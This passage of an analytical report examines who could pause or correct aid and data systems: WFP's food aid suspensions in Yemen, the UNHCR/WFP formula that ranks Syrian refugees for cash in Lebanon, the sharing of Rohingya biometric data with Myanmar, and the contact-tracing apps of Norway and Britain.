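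The calculation also treats a ration lost today as equal to one gained next year, but next year's ration can't help a child who is starving now. It also offsets some people's losses with other people's gains. Families in Sana'a lost their food to secure a safeguard for people across the north, although they had not stolen anything and could not make their rulers sign.

The evidence of harm in 2019 is mostly anecdotal. Juma'a Saleh, a mother of eight in Sana'a, said in the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Yemenis welcome return of food aid in Sanaa* (2019) that she often could not find food for her children during the suspension. She borrowed money from neighbours and went without medicine for her daughter's kidney condition so she could buy food.

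The later pause provides stronger evidence. WFP reported that severe food deprivation in northern Yemen nearly doubled in the 12 months to September 2024, reaching 37% of households, after most of a year without general distributions. Poverty and the war also contributed, but the timing and size of the increase support the 22 aid organisations that objected to the pause in December 2023. In a statement published by the International Rescue Committee (2023), they warned that restarting aid would take at least four months even after an agreement, because the pause had disrupted supply chains.

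The figures from 2025 are harder to interpret. The share of households across Yemen without enough food peaked at 70% in July, before WFP suspended its northern work, and had fallen to 61% by November. These figures include the south, where WFP was still distributing food, and WFP attributed early improvement in the north to public salaries, seasonal work and its own August distributions, so the fall does not show that stopping aid reduced hunger. By May 2026 the national share was 62%, and severe deprivation had risen from 31% to 36% in a month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Hunger Worsens in Yemen’s Houthi-Controlled Areas, Ports Lose $1.4 Billion* (2026).

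Jan Egeland, the head of the Norwegian Refugee Council, said after visiting Sana'a that "millions and millions" were starving in the north by November 2026. He blamed restrictions on aid groups as well as a lack of money, and said that only WFP had the capacity to feed everyone there (Al-Monitor, *'Millions starving' in Yemen's north, NGO head tells AFP*, 2026).

The 2019 suspension is easier to defend than the 2023 pause. WFP had evidence of theft, gave a month's public notice, limited the suspension to one city, protected the nutrition programmes and asked the authorities to honour an agreement they had already signed. The weak point was that WFP resumed food aid in return for another promise. It could have agreed dates for registering each district, with outside monitors to confirm progress, though if a date was missed it would have had to decide again whether to suspend aid.

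The 2023 pause is harder to judge as a bargaining tactic because WFP may not have had enough money to continue. But if it had enough for some of the families on both sides' lists, feeding them while talks continued would have been better than stopping everywhere. The authorities would have had to allow a partial distribution, and they could have refused that too.

WFP could also offer the Houthi authorities an incentive without withholding food. The authorities had asked for cash, and the August 2019 agreement allowed WFP to introduce cash payments once registration was complete. An agency can make a new benefit like this conditional on a safeguard while it keeps delivering basic rations. However, some food will continue to go missing in the meantime, and officials who profit from the theft may prefer to let it continue.

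## The host government: ranking Syrian refugees for aid in Lebanon

Since 2016, WFP and UNHCR have used a statistical formula to choose which Syrian refugee families in Lebanon receive cash. Lebanon's government, unlike the Houthi movement, is internationally recognised, so the agencies need its consent in law as well as in practice. It has stopped UNHCR registering refugees, objected to the currency of the payments and obtained refugees' personal data. There is no public evidence that it has ever ordered a change to the formula.

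The formula is a regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly different traits are associated with an outcome. It is much simpler than modern AI, but a more advanced model would rely on the same registration records and bank cards, so the government could put the same pressure on the agencies.

### How the formula ranks families

The agencies do not know what most refugee families spend. Each year they survey a few thousand families in detail, while UNHCR keeps basic records on all the families it knows of. Based on the survey, the formula identifies which traits in the records go with low spending, then predicts every family's spending without a home visit.

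*Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 version of the ranking. Interviewers recorded the spending of 4,364 households across Lebanon's 26 districts. The researchers matched these households to their UNHCR records, which list people's age, sex, education, former occupation, home region in Syria, current district, disabilities and some medical needs, but not their possessions. To predict spending, they used lasso regression, which gives each trait a weight and drops those that add little to the prediction. Families near the bottom of the resulting ranking averaged 5.5 members, compared with 2.2 near the top, and had far fewer men of working age.

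The agencies classed a family as "severely vulnerable" if its predicted spending was below $87 per person per month. This cut-off came from the Lebanese government's estimate of what a typical family needs to survive.

The example below uses invented weights because the agencies keep the real ones confidential. The formula predicts the logarithm of spending, so each trait raises or lowers predicted spending by a percentage.

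| Step | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prediction per person | $150.00 | $150.00 |
| Five members: 10% less for each after the first | $98.42 | $98.42 |
| Head of family has only primary schooling: 10% less | $88.57 | $88.57 |
| One member has a disability: 3% less | Does not apply | $85.92 |
| Position against the $87 line | Just above, not eligible | Just below, eligible |

The two predictions differ by less than $3. In 2018 a family of five on the full package received $175 a month from UNHCR and $27 per person from WFP for food, a total of $310. But Family B would probably have missed the $175 too. *Accountability to Affected Populations (AAP) Cash Assistance in Lebanon* (Smith, 2019) reports that there was enough money to give general-purpose cash to less than a third of severely vulnerable households. The agencies started with the lowest scores and worked upwards until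 the money ran out, so the budget set a second cut-off well below $87.

### How often the formula is wrong

Altındağ and colleagues compared the formula with other methods, including a short survey of each household's possessions and living conditions. They measured how many families above the line each method selected and how many below it each method missed.

| Method | Selected families above the line | Families below the line that it missed |
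|---|---|---|
| Lasso regression on existing records | 30.9% | 26.7% |
| Ordinary regression on existing records | 36.4% | 25.9% |
| Random forest (many combined decision trees) on existing records | 39.1% | 23.1% |
| Lasso regression on a short household survey | 28.6% | 24.3% |

About half the families were below the line, so choosing half of them at random would have given error rates of about 50%. The formula did much better but still missed more than one in four of the families it was meant to find.

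The household survey was only about two percentage points more accurate, and adding one question about housing type to UNHCR's records would have closed the gap. Altındağ and colleagues estimated that visiting all 200,000 households would cost $5 million, enough to support more than 2,300 extra families for a year. The formula wrongly excluded roughly that many additional families.

In July 2018 the researchers also ran a blind test, in which interviewers visited 521 households outside the original survey without knowing what the formula had predicted for them. The error rates were 29% to 30%, slightly lower than the 31% to 32% the researchers had expected in the districts tested. Three of the researchers worked for UNHCR in Lebanon, but the blind test left them little room to favour the formula. The test's main limitation is that it covered only 11 of the 26 districts.

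These results became less useful after Lebanon's economy collapsed in late 2019. By 2021, 88% of Syrian refugee households were in extreme poverty, so the agencies mostly had to choose among extremely poor families. O'Callaghan, Trembley and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the UNHCR/WFP Joint Action for Multipurpose Cash Assistance in Lebanon*, found that only a fraction of a dollar separated many thousands of households in the ranking. In June 2022, 264,000 households qualified for general-purpose cash and 176,000 received it.

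A family that borrowed money for food seemed better off than it was because the survey counted the borrowed money as spending. The formula also underestimated the needs of small households, families with elderly members and people in Beirut, where living costs were higher. These errors, like the one involving the herding family's dying animals, came from the formula, so correcting a family's record could not fix them.

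Development Analytics, a consultancy that recalibrated the formula each year for the agencies, made several changes. For example, it lowered the model's maximum working age from 65 to 50, because refugees' health declined earlier than usual. The two main error rates fell from about 31% each in 2018 to 25% and 23% in 2019.

### Appealing against a confidential formula

Families usually learned the result by text message. In November 2022 a refugee in the town of Arsal told Syria Direct about a text saying that his family's cash aid would end in January because of budget constraints. It did not explain why his family had been cut instead of another.

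O'Callaghan and colleagues found that refugees did not understand why the agencies selected or dropped them, and that many staff had only a limited grasp of the method. One partner organisation said it could not report families who were wrongly receiving aid because it did not know what the formula counted. But when Development Analytics asked refugees about the selection, half called it quite fair and 20% called it unfair.

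The agencies feared that families would give false information if they knew the criteria. The fear was reasonable, since the evaluation found that many households described themselves as headed by a woman to get more help. But secrecy had not prevented this, and UNHCR could check changes to its records. The agencies could have published the main traits without the weights, as earlier studies had recommended.

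Secrecy also caused trouble between communities. From discussions with 150 Syrians and Lebanese, De Soye and Saghir (2026) conclude in *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* that the formula's opacity was the main source of misinformation about cash aid. Participants thought selection was inconsistent or a matter of luck, and they were partly right, because so many scores near the budget cut-off were similar.

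The agencies introduced an appeals process in 2018, but at first it could not correct the formula's errors. It reconsidered only families that the formula had classed as severely vulnerable but that had been left out for lack of money. The agencies reinstated 3,000 families from about 90,000 complaints. A review concluded that it would have been cheaper and fairer to add 3,000 families to the original list.

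In the next cycle the agencies redesigned the process around groups that the formula tended to miss, such as elderly people without support and single mothers caring for children with special needs. Staff checked each appeal against profiles of these groups. In the 2021–22 cycle, 92,479 households appealed and the agencies added 10,530. At most 11% of appeals succeeded, and probably fewer, because the agencies also looked for families in the most vulnerable groups who had not appealed. In 2023 they selected 13,500 families through the process, 5% of all families receiving aid, according to WFP's *Joint Cash Assistance Operation for Basic Needs*.

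Families did not know which profiles counted, so many appealed with no chance of success, and those whose appeals failed never received an answer. Out-of-date records were another obstacle. One person interviewed for the evaluation said only 58% of registration data in 2022 was less than two years old, and some families had waited more than three years to register a child.

An appeal could restore one family's aid without correcting the same error for similar families. The agencies partly addressed this problem in the 2022–23 cycle, when they began using the profiles in the initial selection. Successful appeals had helped show which groups the formula missed, but the agencies alone decided whether to act on that evidence.

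### What the government demanded

In May 2015, when Lebanon already hosted more than a million registered Syrians, the government told UNHCR to stop registering them. UNHCR complied. The suspension was still in force at the end of 2025, according to UNHCR's *Operational update Lebanon* (2026).

UNHCR partly worked around the order by "recording" later arrivals without registering them and giving them a barcode instead of a refugee certificate. They could still be considered for cash because the formula covers everyone known to UNHCR, not only registered refugees. It is unclear whether the government formally agreed to this arrangement. The order still weakened the legal position of the many refugees who were only recorded, because they could not use a UNHCR certificate to renew their residence permits.

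The government also influenced how much families received. When the Lebanese pound collapsed, donors' dollars bought many more pounds, so the agencies could have paid each family more. They mostly added families instead, nearly doubling the number they had planned to support. O'Callaghan and colleagues attribute this partly to refugees' wish to include more people and partly to the government's position on cash for Syrians. Many Lebanese had become poor themselves and resented the payments.

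The dispute over dollars began in 2023. Since December 2019 families had been able to withdraw their aid only in pounds, at a negotiated exchange rate that by 2022 was close to the market rate. By early 2023 a family of five needed nearly 12 million pounds a month, and the largest banknote was worth 100,000. Cash machines ran out of notes and crowds formed. In May the agencies again let families choose between pounds and dollars. WFP says this followed consultation with the government and others.

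Ministers objected that dollar payments would increase tension with poor Lebanese and encourage Syrians to stay. Late that month the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Lebanon, Imran Riza, said the agencies would suspend dollar payments for the coming month at the request of the caretaker prime minister and the social affairs minister. The suspension seems to have been short. In August UNHCR surveyed recipients about the choice of currency, and WFP later described the option as available since May.

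The agencies had good practical reasons to pay in dollars. Between April and May, the share of people who had to visit several cash machines fell from 36% to 17%. The share reporting safety problems when they collected money fell from 12% in February to 2% in May. The agencies temporarily gave up the change but continued the payments, and they ultimately kept the choice of currency. They do not appear to have obtained a promise from the government not to object again.

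The government's demand for refugee data was harder to reverse. Ministers wanted UNHCR's records on Syrians, partly to tell refugees apart from people who travelled to and from Syria. UNHCR had reason to hesitate, because the Lebanese army had deported Syrians in spring 2023, some of them registered refugees. In August 2023 UNHCR agreed to share basic data with General Security, the agency that controls borders and residence permits.

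UNHCR said that, in return, the government promised not to use the data in ways contrary to international law and reaffirmed its commitment not to send people back to danger. The full agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell who may check how officials use the data or what happens if they break the promise. UNHCR could resume registration or dollar payments if the government changed its mind, but UN immunity does not let it take back General Security's copy of the data.

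None of these demands concerned the formula's weights. The closest thing to such a demand appears in undated meeting notes on UNHCR's data site, which record a call for all cash programmes to coordinate with the social affairs ministry and follow the criteria of Aman, Lebanon's own cash programme. It is unclear whether this was meant to cover aid for Syrians.

### Funding cuts and returns to Syria

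A shortage of money caused the largest recent changes. In December 2023 the agencies cut the number of families they supported by 30%. Between January and September 2025, the number of people receiving monthly cash aid fell from 830,000 to 663,000, according to WFP (2025). For the six months from November 2025, 838,000 refugees qualified for help, but the agencies had money for only 422,000.

The agencies suspended appeals in April 2025 so that they could spend all the available money on families selected at the start. Appeals were still closed for the June to August 2026 cycle because it was too short for them, according to WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026). Families could still complain and ask for advice, but the agencies would not reconsider families for aid.

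This argument has some force, because reserving places for successful appeals means other poor families miss out at first. But keeping some form of appeal would have had only a modest effect on those families. If the agencies had reserved 5% of places, the share they filled through appeals in 2023, about 4,500 of the 90,300 households selected for November 2025 would have had to wait. These households would have had the weakest claims under the formula, and some of their places would have gone to families the formula was known to miss. The case for a reserve is weaker if the profiles now used in the initial selection already find most of these families, but that is harder to check without appeals.

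At the same time, many refugees were going home after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. In July 2025 the Lebanese government launched a voluntary return plan with UN support. By the end of October UNHCR had closed the records of 335,749 Syrians whom it knew or presumed to have returned that year. Only 32,093 had returned with its help, according to UNHCR's *Lebanon Operational update* (2025). About 106,000 other people had arrived in Lebanon from Syria since December 2024.

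UNHCR began checking who was still in Lebanon so that the agencies would not pay people who had left. From June 2025, WFP suspended payments to 42,000 households, or about 200,000 people, until they completed the check. By mid-September it had reinstated around 20,000, apparently households rather than individuals. If so, nearly half the suspended households were still in the country and had gone without cash for up to three months.

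WFP could instead have kept paying until UNHCR had evidence that a family had left. Paying all 42,000 households at the maximum rate of $145 a month for a family of five would have cost up to $6 million a month. Some of that money would have gone to absent families while eligible ones received nothing. A shorter deadline for checks, or partial payments in the meantime, would have shared the risk more evenly.

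In a separate study of food aid for Lebanese families, WFP found that those who lost assistance ate less well and borrowed more, and that giving them more notice did not reduce the harm.

### Who could correct a result and who could change the system

| Party | One family's result | The whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee families | Could update their records, and appeal until April 2025 | Could comment, but not require a change |
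| UNHCR and WFP | Could add, suspend or reinstate a family | Chose the formula, budget cut-off and appeal rules |
| Lebanese government | No known role in individual rankings | Stopped registration, delayed dollar payments and obtained data |
| Donors | No known role in individual rankings | Set the budget and pressed for more identity checks |
| The bank | Could block or replace a card | Controlled most of the places where families could collect cash |

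The donors influenced the programme's rules as well as its funding. In 2019 they asked the agencies to check recipients' identities four times a year instead of twice. Families who missed a check could lose their payments, so the extra checks, meant to prevent fraud, also gave each family more chances to be cut off by mistake.

No outside body could make the agencies change the formula. CAMEALEON, a group of NGOs, was set up to monitor WFP's cash programme independently but could make few formal recommendations on targeting. The *Independent Evaluation of CAMEALEON* attributes this to WFP sharing the system with UNHCR, which was not part of the monitoring arrangement. WFP also sat on the group's steering committee, and its role in approving the research remained a concern. A reviewer with confidential access to the weights and the authority to report on both agencies could have tested the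 formula without revealing to families how to manipulate it.

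## The people affected: Rohingya registration in Bangladesh

Refugees in Lebanon could ask the agencies to reconsider one family's aid, but they could not stop the ranking. In November 2018, Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh went on strike to try to stop a system that registered their fingerprints and irises. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in Myanmar, which denies them citizenship and calls them Bengalis. More than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape a military crackdown.

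Like the register WFP wanted in Yemen, the system only matched identities and did not use modern AI. The refugees objected mainly to where their data might go, and they would have the same reason to object if an AI system held the records.

### One registration, two purposes

Bangladesh's home ministry registered the new Rohingya arrivals in 2017. In January 2018 the government and UNHCR signed a memorandum on sharing data, and in June they began a joint registration to update the earlier records, according to UNHCR's *Bangladesh Refugee Emergency Factsheet* (2019). Staff recorded each family's members, place of origin and relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other services. UNHCR stored the records in its own database and shared much of the data with the government.

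The registration also supported plans to send refugees back to Myanmar. Under a 2017 agreement with Myanmar, Bangladesh had to vet refugees before Myanmar decided who was eligible to return, and Bangladesh's records lacked the necessary detail. UNHCR thought registration could help the refugees too, because most had no papers proving they came from Myanmar and might never be allowed back without proof.

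### The strike of November 2018

Some refugees refused the cards, and the authorities pressured them. Fortify Rights' *Refugees fear forced returns to Myanmar amidst threats, physical assault* reports that on 1 November security officers summoned 18 majhis (camp block leaders) and hit and threatened them to make them tell their blocks to accept the cards.

On 26 November camp leaders called a three-day strike. The Irrawaddy reported that they wanted the word "Rohingya" on the cards, an end to forced registration and biometric collection, and a promise not to share existing data with Myanmar. They also wanted UNHCR and the authorities to consult them. They feared that Myanmar would use the data to label them foreigners or members of the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), the armed group whose attacks preceded the 2017 crackdown.

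The refugees could withhold only their labour, and they went on strike. Markets closed, and Rohingya teachers, health workers and aid agency staff stayed at home, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rohingya Refugees Protest, Strike Against Smart ID Cards Issued in Bangladesh Camps*. But one community leader told the Irrawaddy that people were observing the strike only where officials had already handed out cards.

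A UNHCR spokesman told Reuters that the data would help refugees get protection and services in Bangladesh. The country's refugee commissioner said the refugees had no reason to protest because the government had postponed their return. Officials told the Daily Star that nobody had forced the cards on anyone.

The leaders called off the strike on its first day, after the government and UNHCR agreed to meet them, according to Asia Times. The strikers apparently won none of their main demands. Asia Times also reported that the cards now listed the refugees' ethnicity, but this seems to be wrong. The Engine Room's *Understanding the Lived Effects of Digital ID* describes UNHCR as refusing to print it, in line with a practice that grew out of the use of ethnic records in the Nazi-occupied Netherlands and in Rwanda. Registration also continued. By June 2019 more than 374,000 people had cards and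 staff were registering 4,500 a day, according to UNHCR's *Operational Update Bangladesh* (2019).

### What Human Rights Watch found

Between September 2020 and March 2021, Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees about their registration, along with 20 aid workers, lawyers and other observers. Its *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names since 2018, with biometric and other data for each person. Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 of these refugees to return. UNHCR said it had no role in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that those sent from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration, including images of thumbprints.

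Of the 24 refugees, 23 said that staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. One of them saw on his receipt that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing without asking him. The receipt was only in English, which three of the 24 could read. The one refugee who remembered being asked about sharing said, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card." Twenty-one learned that they were on the lists only after Myanmar had cleared them, and all of them went into hiding in other camps. Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return to Myanmar.

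The interviews cannot show how often staff failed to ask people about sharing their data, because the sample was far from typical. Of the 24 people interviewed, 21 had been cleared for return, compared with about 5% of everyone on Bangladesh's lists. This also makes their answers harder to dismiss, since 12 of the 21 joined the lists in 2019, when Bangladesh was using the joint data. If staff had followed UNHCR's procedure, all 12 would have agreed to the sharing, but at least 11 said nobody had raised it.

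### UNHCR's reply

UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. According to its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), staff asked refugees separately about sharing their data with Myanmar and with aid organisations. Staff counselled refugees in their own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking signatures. UNHCR said families who refused were still registered and received the same services as everyone else. It said the purpose of sharing the data was to establish where refugees had lived and support their right to return.

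UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had found no harm to refugees from the data sharing. It acknowledged that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases. UNHCR carried out several risk assessments before signing the memorandum, but not a "full-fledged" data protection impact assessment, which Human Rights Watch says UNHCR's policy required.

The two accounts differ partly over what counts as a link to repatriation. In September 2018 a UNHCR registration officer told Rohingya radio listeners that the card was not connected with returning to Myanmar, although Bangladesh would share limited information about who they were and where they came from. UNHCR held that checking eligibility is separate from sending anyone back. The distinction is real, but a listener could easily have missed that Myanmar would receive photographs and thumbprints.

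Both accounts could be partly true, since some staff may have asked carefully while others ticked a box to save time. UNHCR said the vast majority of refugees consented, but did not say how many refused. It could publish the number of refusals at each registration site without identifying anyone. If a site registered tens of thousands of people and recorded no refusals, staff there probably did not offer a real choice. Human Rights Watch asked UNHCR to investigate, but no findings appear to be public.

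### What a refusal is worth

UNHCR says families could refuse to have their data shared with Myanmar and lose nothing. This rule protected only families who knew about it and believed it. UNHCR also reports that restrictions on work and movement keep the refugees highly dependent on aid. Someone who fears losing their registration card may consent even if they object to sharing their data, so a high rate of consent is weak evidence that people wanted their data shared.

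Refugees who refused biometrics altogether lost their food aid. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) describes 300 to 400 families, many of them in Bangladesh since the early 1990s, who refused to give fingerprints and iris scans in a new registration drive. UNHCR confirmed in March 2025 that they could receive no humanitarian assistance until they enrolled. It argued that biometrics prevent fraud and maintain donors' confidence, and said the families could still use schools and health care. The families' representatives said clinics had turned people away.

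The families held a sit-in, wrote to the authorities and complained to four UN special rapporteurs. It is unclear whether they got their rations back.

The risk of fraud from these families was small. If each had five members, 400 families would be about 2,000 people, or 0.17% of the 1.19 million refugees in Bangladesh in March 2026. Even if all of them had collected double rations, the food bill would have risen by less than 0.2%. UNHCR's stronger argument is that an exemption might encourage many more people to refuse. It could have tested this by giving the families a paper ration card with photographs while an independent reviewer considered their objections.

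A family that refuses also protects only its own data. Refusing cannot change the wording on the card, require an impact assessment or stop the government from sending everyone else's records abroad. The strikers were asking for those wider changes.

### Why a late stop could not undo the transfer

Refugees had more success in refusing to go back than in protecting their data. None of the first 2,200 people approved for return came to the border on the appointed day in November 2018, and a second attempt in August 2019 also failed. Officials need refugees' cooperation on the day to send them home without force, but once refugees have been scanned, officials can share their data without any further cooperation.

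| When someone stops the sharing | What the stop prevents | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Before a family registers | Any use of its new biometric data | The home ministry's 2017 records |
| During the strike, November 2018 | The use of joint data in lists sent from 2019 | Names already sent in 2018 |
| After Human Rights Watch's report, June 2021 | The transfer of new or updated records | Myanmar's copy of at least 830,000 records |
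| In 2026 | Access by more Bangladeshi agencies | Myanmar's copy, and its decisions based on it |

The strike therefore came early enough that it could have kept the joint registration's data from Myanmar. Refugees who first heard about the transfer when Myanmar cleared them had no chance to stop it. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition requires people to ask for a stop whenever they need one, which they cannot do if nobody tells them what the system is doing.

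In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that biometric data is virtually impossible to get rid of once collected or shared. Refugees cannot replace their fingerprints the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. Bangladesh sent Myanmar images of thumbprints instead of digital scans, but this offers limited protection because software can make a template from a clear image. If a refugee withdrew consent, UNHCR could delete its own record but could not make Myanmar delete its copy.

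Myanmar still uses the lists. In August 2026 its foreign ministry said it had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 people on them, according to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). It accepted 308,797 as former residents of Rakhine, could not verify 113,507, and said the other 4,241 had been involved in terrorist activities. The number of people on the lists is almost the same as in 2021, so these decisions probably rest mostly on data that Bangladesh had handed over by then.

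The strikers had predicted labels of this kind. Myanmar may have taken the accusations from older lists of suspects, but the transfer gave it photographs and thumbprints to identify the people it accuses. A falsely accused refugee could be arrested on returning to Myanmar, and has no obvious way to contest the accusation from a camp in Bangladesh.

The figures also partly support UNHCR's argument. Myanmar has now acknowledged that more than 300,000 people it drove out used to live in Rakhine, which may help them claim a right to return. But this acknowledgement does not give them citizenship, and Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026) reports that returns will begin only when Rakhine is more stable.

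### More users for the same records

Bangladesh's Election Commission has since wanted to use the data to keep Rohingya off the electoral roll, by comparing refugees' fingerprints with those of people registering to vote. An agreement in March 2025 was meant to allow this, and refugees objected. In August the commission still had no access, according to *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025).

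UNHCR then agreed to wider access. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists seven government bodies, including the Election Commission, the passport department and the foreign ministry, that will be able to consult refugees' data through a new state database. UNHCR says the government will receive no new categories of data and that the change will bring benefits such as legal SIM cards. Refugees do not need to do anything more to be included, and those who refuse to let UNHCR and the government process their data may be deregistered and lose aid.

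This refusal differs from the one UNHCR described in 2021, which concerned only sharing data with Myanmar. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* gives the agency's mandate, not consent, as the basis for processing data. That is more candid than asking for consent people cannot realistically withhold, but they must then rely on other protections, such as an independent impact assessment and strict limits on who may use the data.

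The main protection against another transfer is a commitment by Bangladesh, which UNHCR attributes to the 2018 memorandum. UNHCR says Bangladesh will not pass data to Myanmar unless UNHCR considers conditions there suitable and the refugee has made an informed choice to return. Yet Bangladesh sent its lists when UNHCR considered conditions unsuitable, so either the memorandum allowed an exception for eligibility checks or Bangladesh broke it. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch it could not release the text without the government's permission, so refugees cannot check what protections it gives them.

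### Who may speak for a camp

The SAFE AI framework of 2026 proposes giving communities a collective power to stop such a system, but someone has to exercise that power for them. In 2018 the majhis, the Rohingya camp leaders, would have been an obvious choice, but the authorities could intimidate them. An aid worker told Human Rights Watch that she saw camp leaders trying to force families onto buses for Myanmar that November.

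The Arakan Rohingya Society for Peace and Human Rights, which helped organise the strike, was more independent. Its leader, Muhib Ullah, had gained his position through activism, and gunmen killed him in the camps in September 2021. Any representative would also have to speak for women and children, who had little voice in either group. UNHCR (2021) counted 52% of the refugees as female and 51% as children.

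Refugees' interests differ as well. The families who refused biometrics in 2025 already had a place in the camps, while people who had recently fled Rakhine needed to enrol. According to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026), the government's decision to allow biometric enrolment let new arrivals obtain cards for food and cooking gas. If established residents had been able to veto biometrics for everyone, new arrivals could have been left without these cards.

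The mandate that representatives need to stop a system should therefore depend on how much stopping it would harm other refugees. Pausing the transfer of data to Myanmar would not have deprived anyone of food, and officials could have resumed it later. An objection from one credible association should have been enough to pause it until an independent reviewer reported, with an exception for refugees who asked to have their own data sent. Halting the cards would have put rations at risk, so it would have needed much broader support, perhaps shown through a secret ballot that included women and new arrivals. It would also have needed a tested paper list as a backup.

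UNHCR could have asked for such a pause in the 2018 memorandum, when Bangladesh still needed its help to collect detailed records. The government might have refused and registered the refugees alone, as it had in 2017, leaving UNHCR with less influence over the data. But Myanmar received the data even with UNHCR participating, and UNHCR's participation made the records more detailed.

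## Regulators and technology companies: COVID-19 contact-tracing apps

Bangladesh could not undo its transfer of Rohingya data because Myanmar had its own copy. Norway's public health institute held the records from its COVID-19 contact-tracing app in its own central database, and it deleted them in June 2020 after the country's data protection regulator objected. Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, also had power over such apps and used it to constrain elected governments.

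The contact-tracing apps served health authorities in peaceful countries with working courts and relied on radio signals and statistical rules instead of modern AI. But an aid agency's app runs on the same kinds of phones, under the same companies' terms, and an NGO may answer to a similar regulator.

### How a phone estimates risk

A contact-tracing app makes each phone broadcast a random code over Bluetooth and record the codes of nearby phones. Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explains the system the two companies built for health authorities. The codes change every 10 to 20 minutes, which makes it harder to track a phone. The system estimates distance from signal strength, which also varies with how someone is holding the phone.

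The health authority decides how close and how long a contact must be to count as risky. Simon Thompson, who ran development of the England and Wales app in 2020, says its threshold was roughly 15 minutes within two metres (*Witness Statement of Simon Thompson*, 2025). He says the tuned algorithm scored about 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means it would rank a risky contact above a harmless one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

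In a *centralised* design, phones upload their contacts to the health authority's server, which looks for matches. Epidemiologists can then see who met whom, but the government also gets a record it could use for other purposes. In a *decentralised* design, the contacts stay on each phone. Users who test positive can choose to add their own codes to a shared list, which every phone downloads at least once a day and compares with the codes it has recorded.

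### Norway's regulator and Smittestopp

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health launched its app, Smittestopp ("infection stop"), on 16 April 2020. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021) describes how the app uploaded both Bluetooth contacts and GPS locations to a central server. The institute kept this data for 30 days, although only the last 14 days mattered for tracing. It tested the alerts in three municipalities but also collected data from users in the other 353. It gathered 9 billion GPS positions in three weeks and used none of them.

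On 12 June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority notified the institute that it intended to temporarily ban the processing of personal data through the app. It gave the institute until 23 June to reply. The authority's statement, republished as the EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), explains why it considered the app disproportionate, meaning that its benefits did not justify its intrusion on privacy.

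The app tracked people continuously, and the institute had not shown why the app needed GPS when several other European countries relied on Bluetooth alone. People who wanted exposure alerts also had to let the institute use their data for research and analysis, although it had not yet built a way to anonymize the data. The app's benefit was also in doubt. Only about 14% of people aged 16 or over used it, and infections were so rare that the institute had said it was difficult to check whether alerts were reaching the right people.

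The Norwegian Institute of Public Health disagreed but complied. It stopped collecting data on 16 June and began deleting what it held. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, argued that Norway would lose time to develop and test the app while it still had no vaccine or effective treatment. She asked people to keep the app on their phones so that the institute could restart it quickly. The institute's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020) reports 1.6 million downloads but fewer than 600,000 active users. The authority imposed the formal ban in July.

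Stoltenberg's argument about timing was reasonable, because a period of low infections is a good time to build and test a warning system, even though the system shows little benefit then. The objections to using GPS and to combining purposes were stronger, because those faults would have remained however fast the virus spread.

However, the app's reach was small. Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) analysed anonymised contacts between 545,354 phones in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*. One iPhone detected another 54% of the time. The server combined both phones' records, so it missed a contact only if both phones did. It therefore caught 79% of contacts between iPhones (1 − 0.46²). With an equal mix of iPhones and Android phones, the figure was 80%.

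Norway's app could detect a contact only if both people used it. If a share *a* of the population uses the app and people mix at random, it detects about 0.8*a*² of all contacts. That is 29% at 60% uptake, but only 1.6% at 14%, Norway's level of use. Elmokashfi and colleagues estimated that human tracers would have missed at least 11% of the close contacts the app found, so the app would have added roughly one in every 600 contacts to those human tracers could find. Friends and colleagues may have installed it together, which would raise the figure, but the calculation supports the regulator's concern about uptake.

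Norway then had no app for six months. The government did not commission a replacement until October, so the regulator was not responsible for the whole gap. The new app, also called Smittestopp, used the Apple-Google system and launched on 21 December. Better tracing might have helped, because the source of infection was unknown for 20% of the cases reported in Norway in the last three months of 2020, according to *The First GAEN-Based COVID-19 Contact Tracing App in Norway*.

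The old app would probably not have filled that gap. The new one identified 80% of close contacts in realistic tests, but by October 2021 only 5,664 of the 210,239 people who had tested positive since its launch had used it to warn others. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* calls the new app "harmless, but probably useless", and argues that distrust left over from the first app made more ambitious features hard to introduce.

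### Britain gives up its central design

Britain abandoned its centralised app without an order from any regulator. NHSX, the health service's digital unit, had been developing the app for a month when Apple and Google announced their system on 10 April 2020. The companies would let health authorities use the system only for decentralised apps that did not collect location data. Britain began piloting its centralised app on the Isle of Wight on 5 May, and the next day started work on a second version that met the companies' conditions.

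On 15 June the officials in charge compared the two in a memo to ministers, Gould and Bailie (2020), in *NHS COVID 19 App*.

| Test | Centralised app | Version using the Apple-Google system |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts detected on iPhones | 4% | 99% |
| Contacts detected on Android phones | 69% | 99% |
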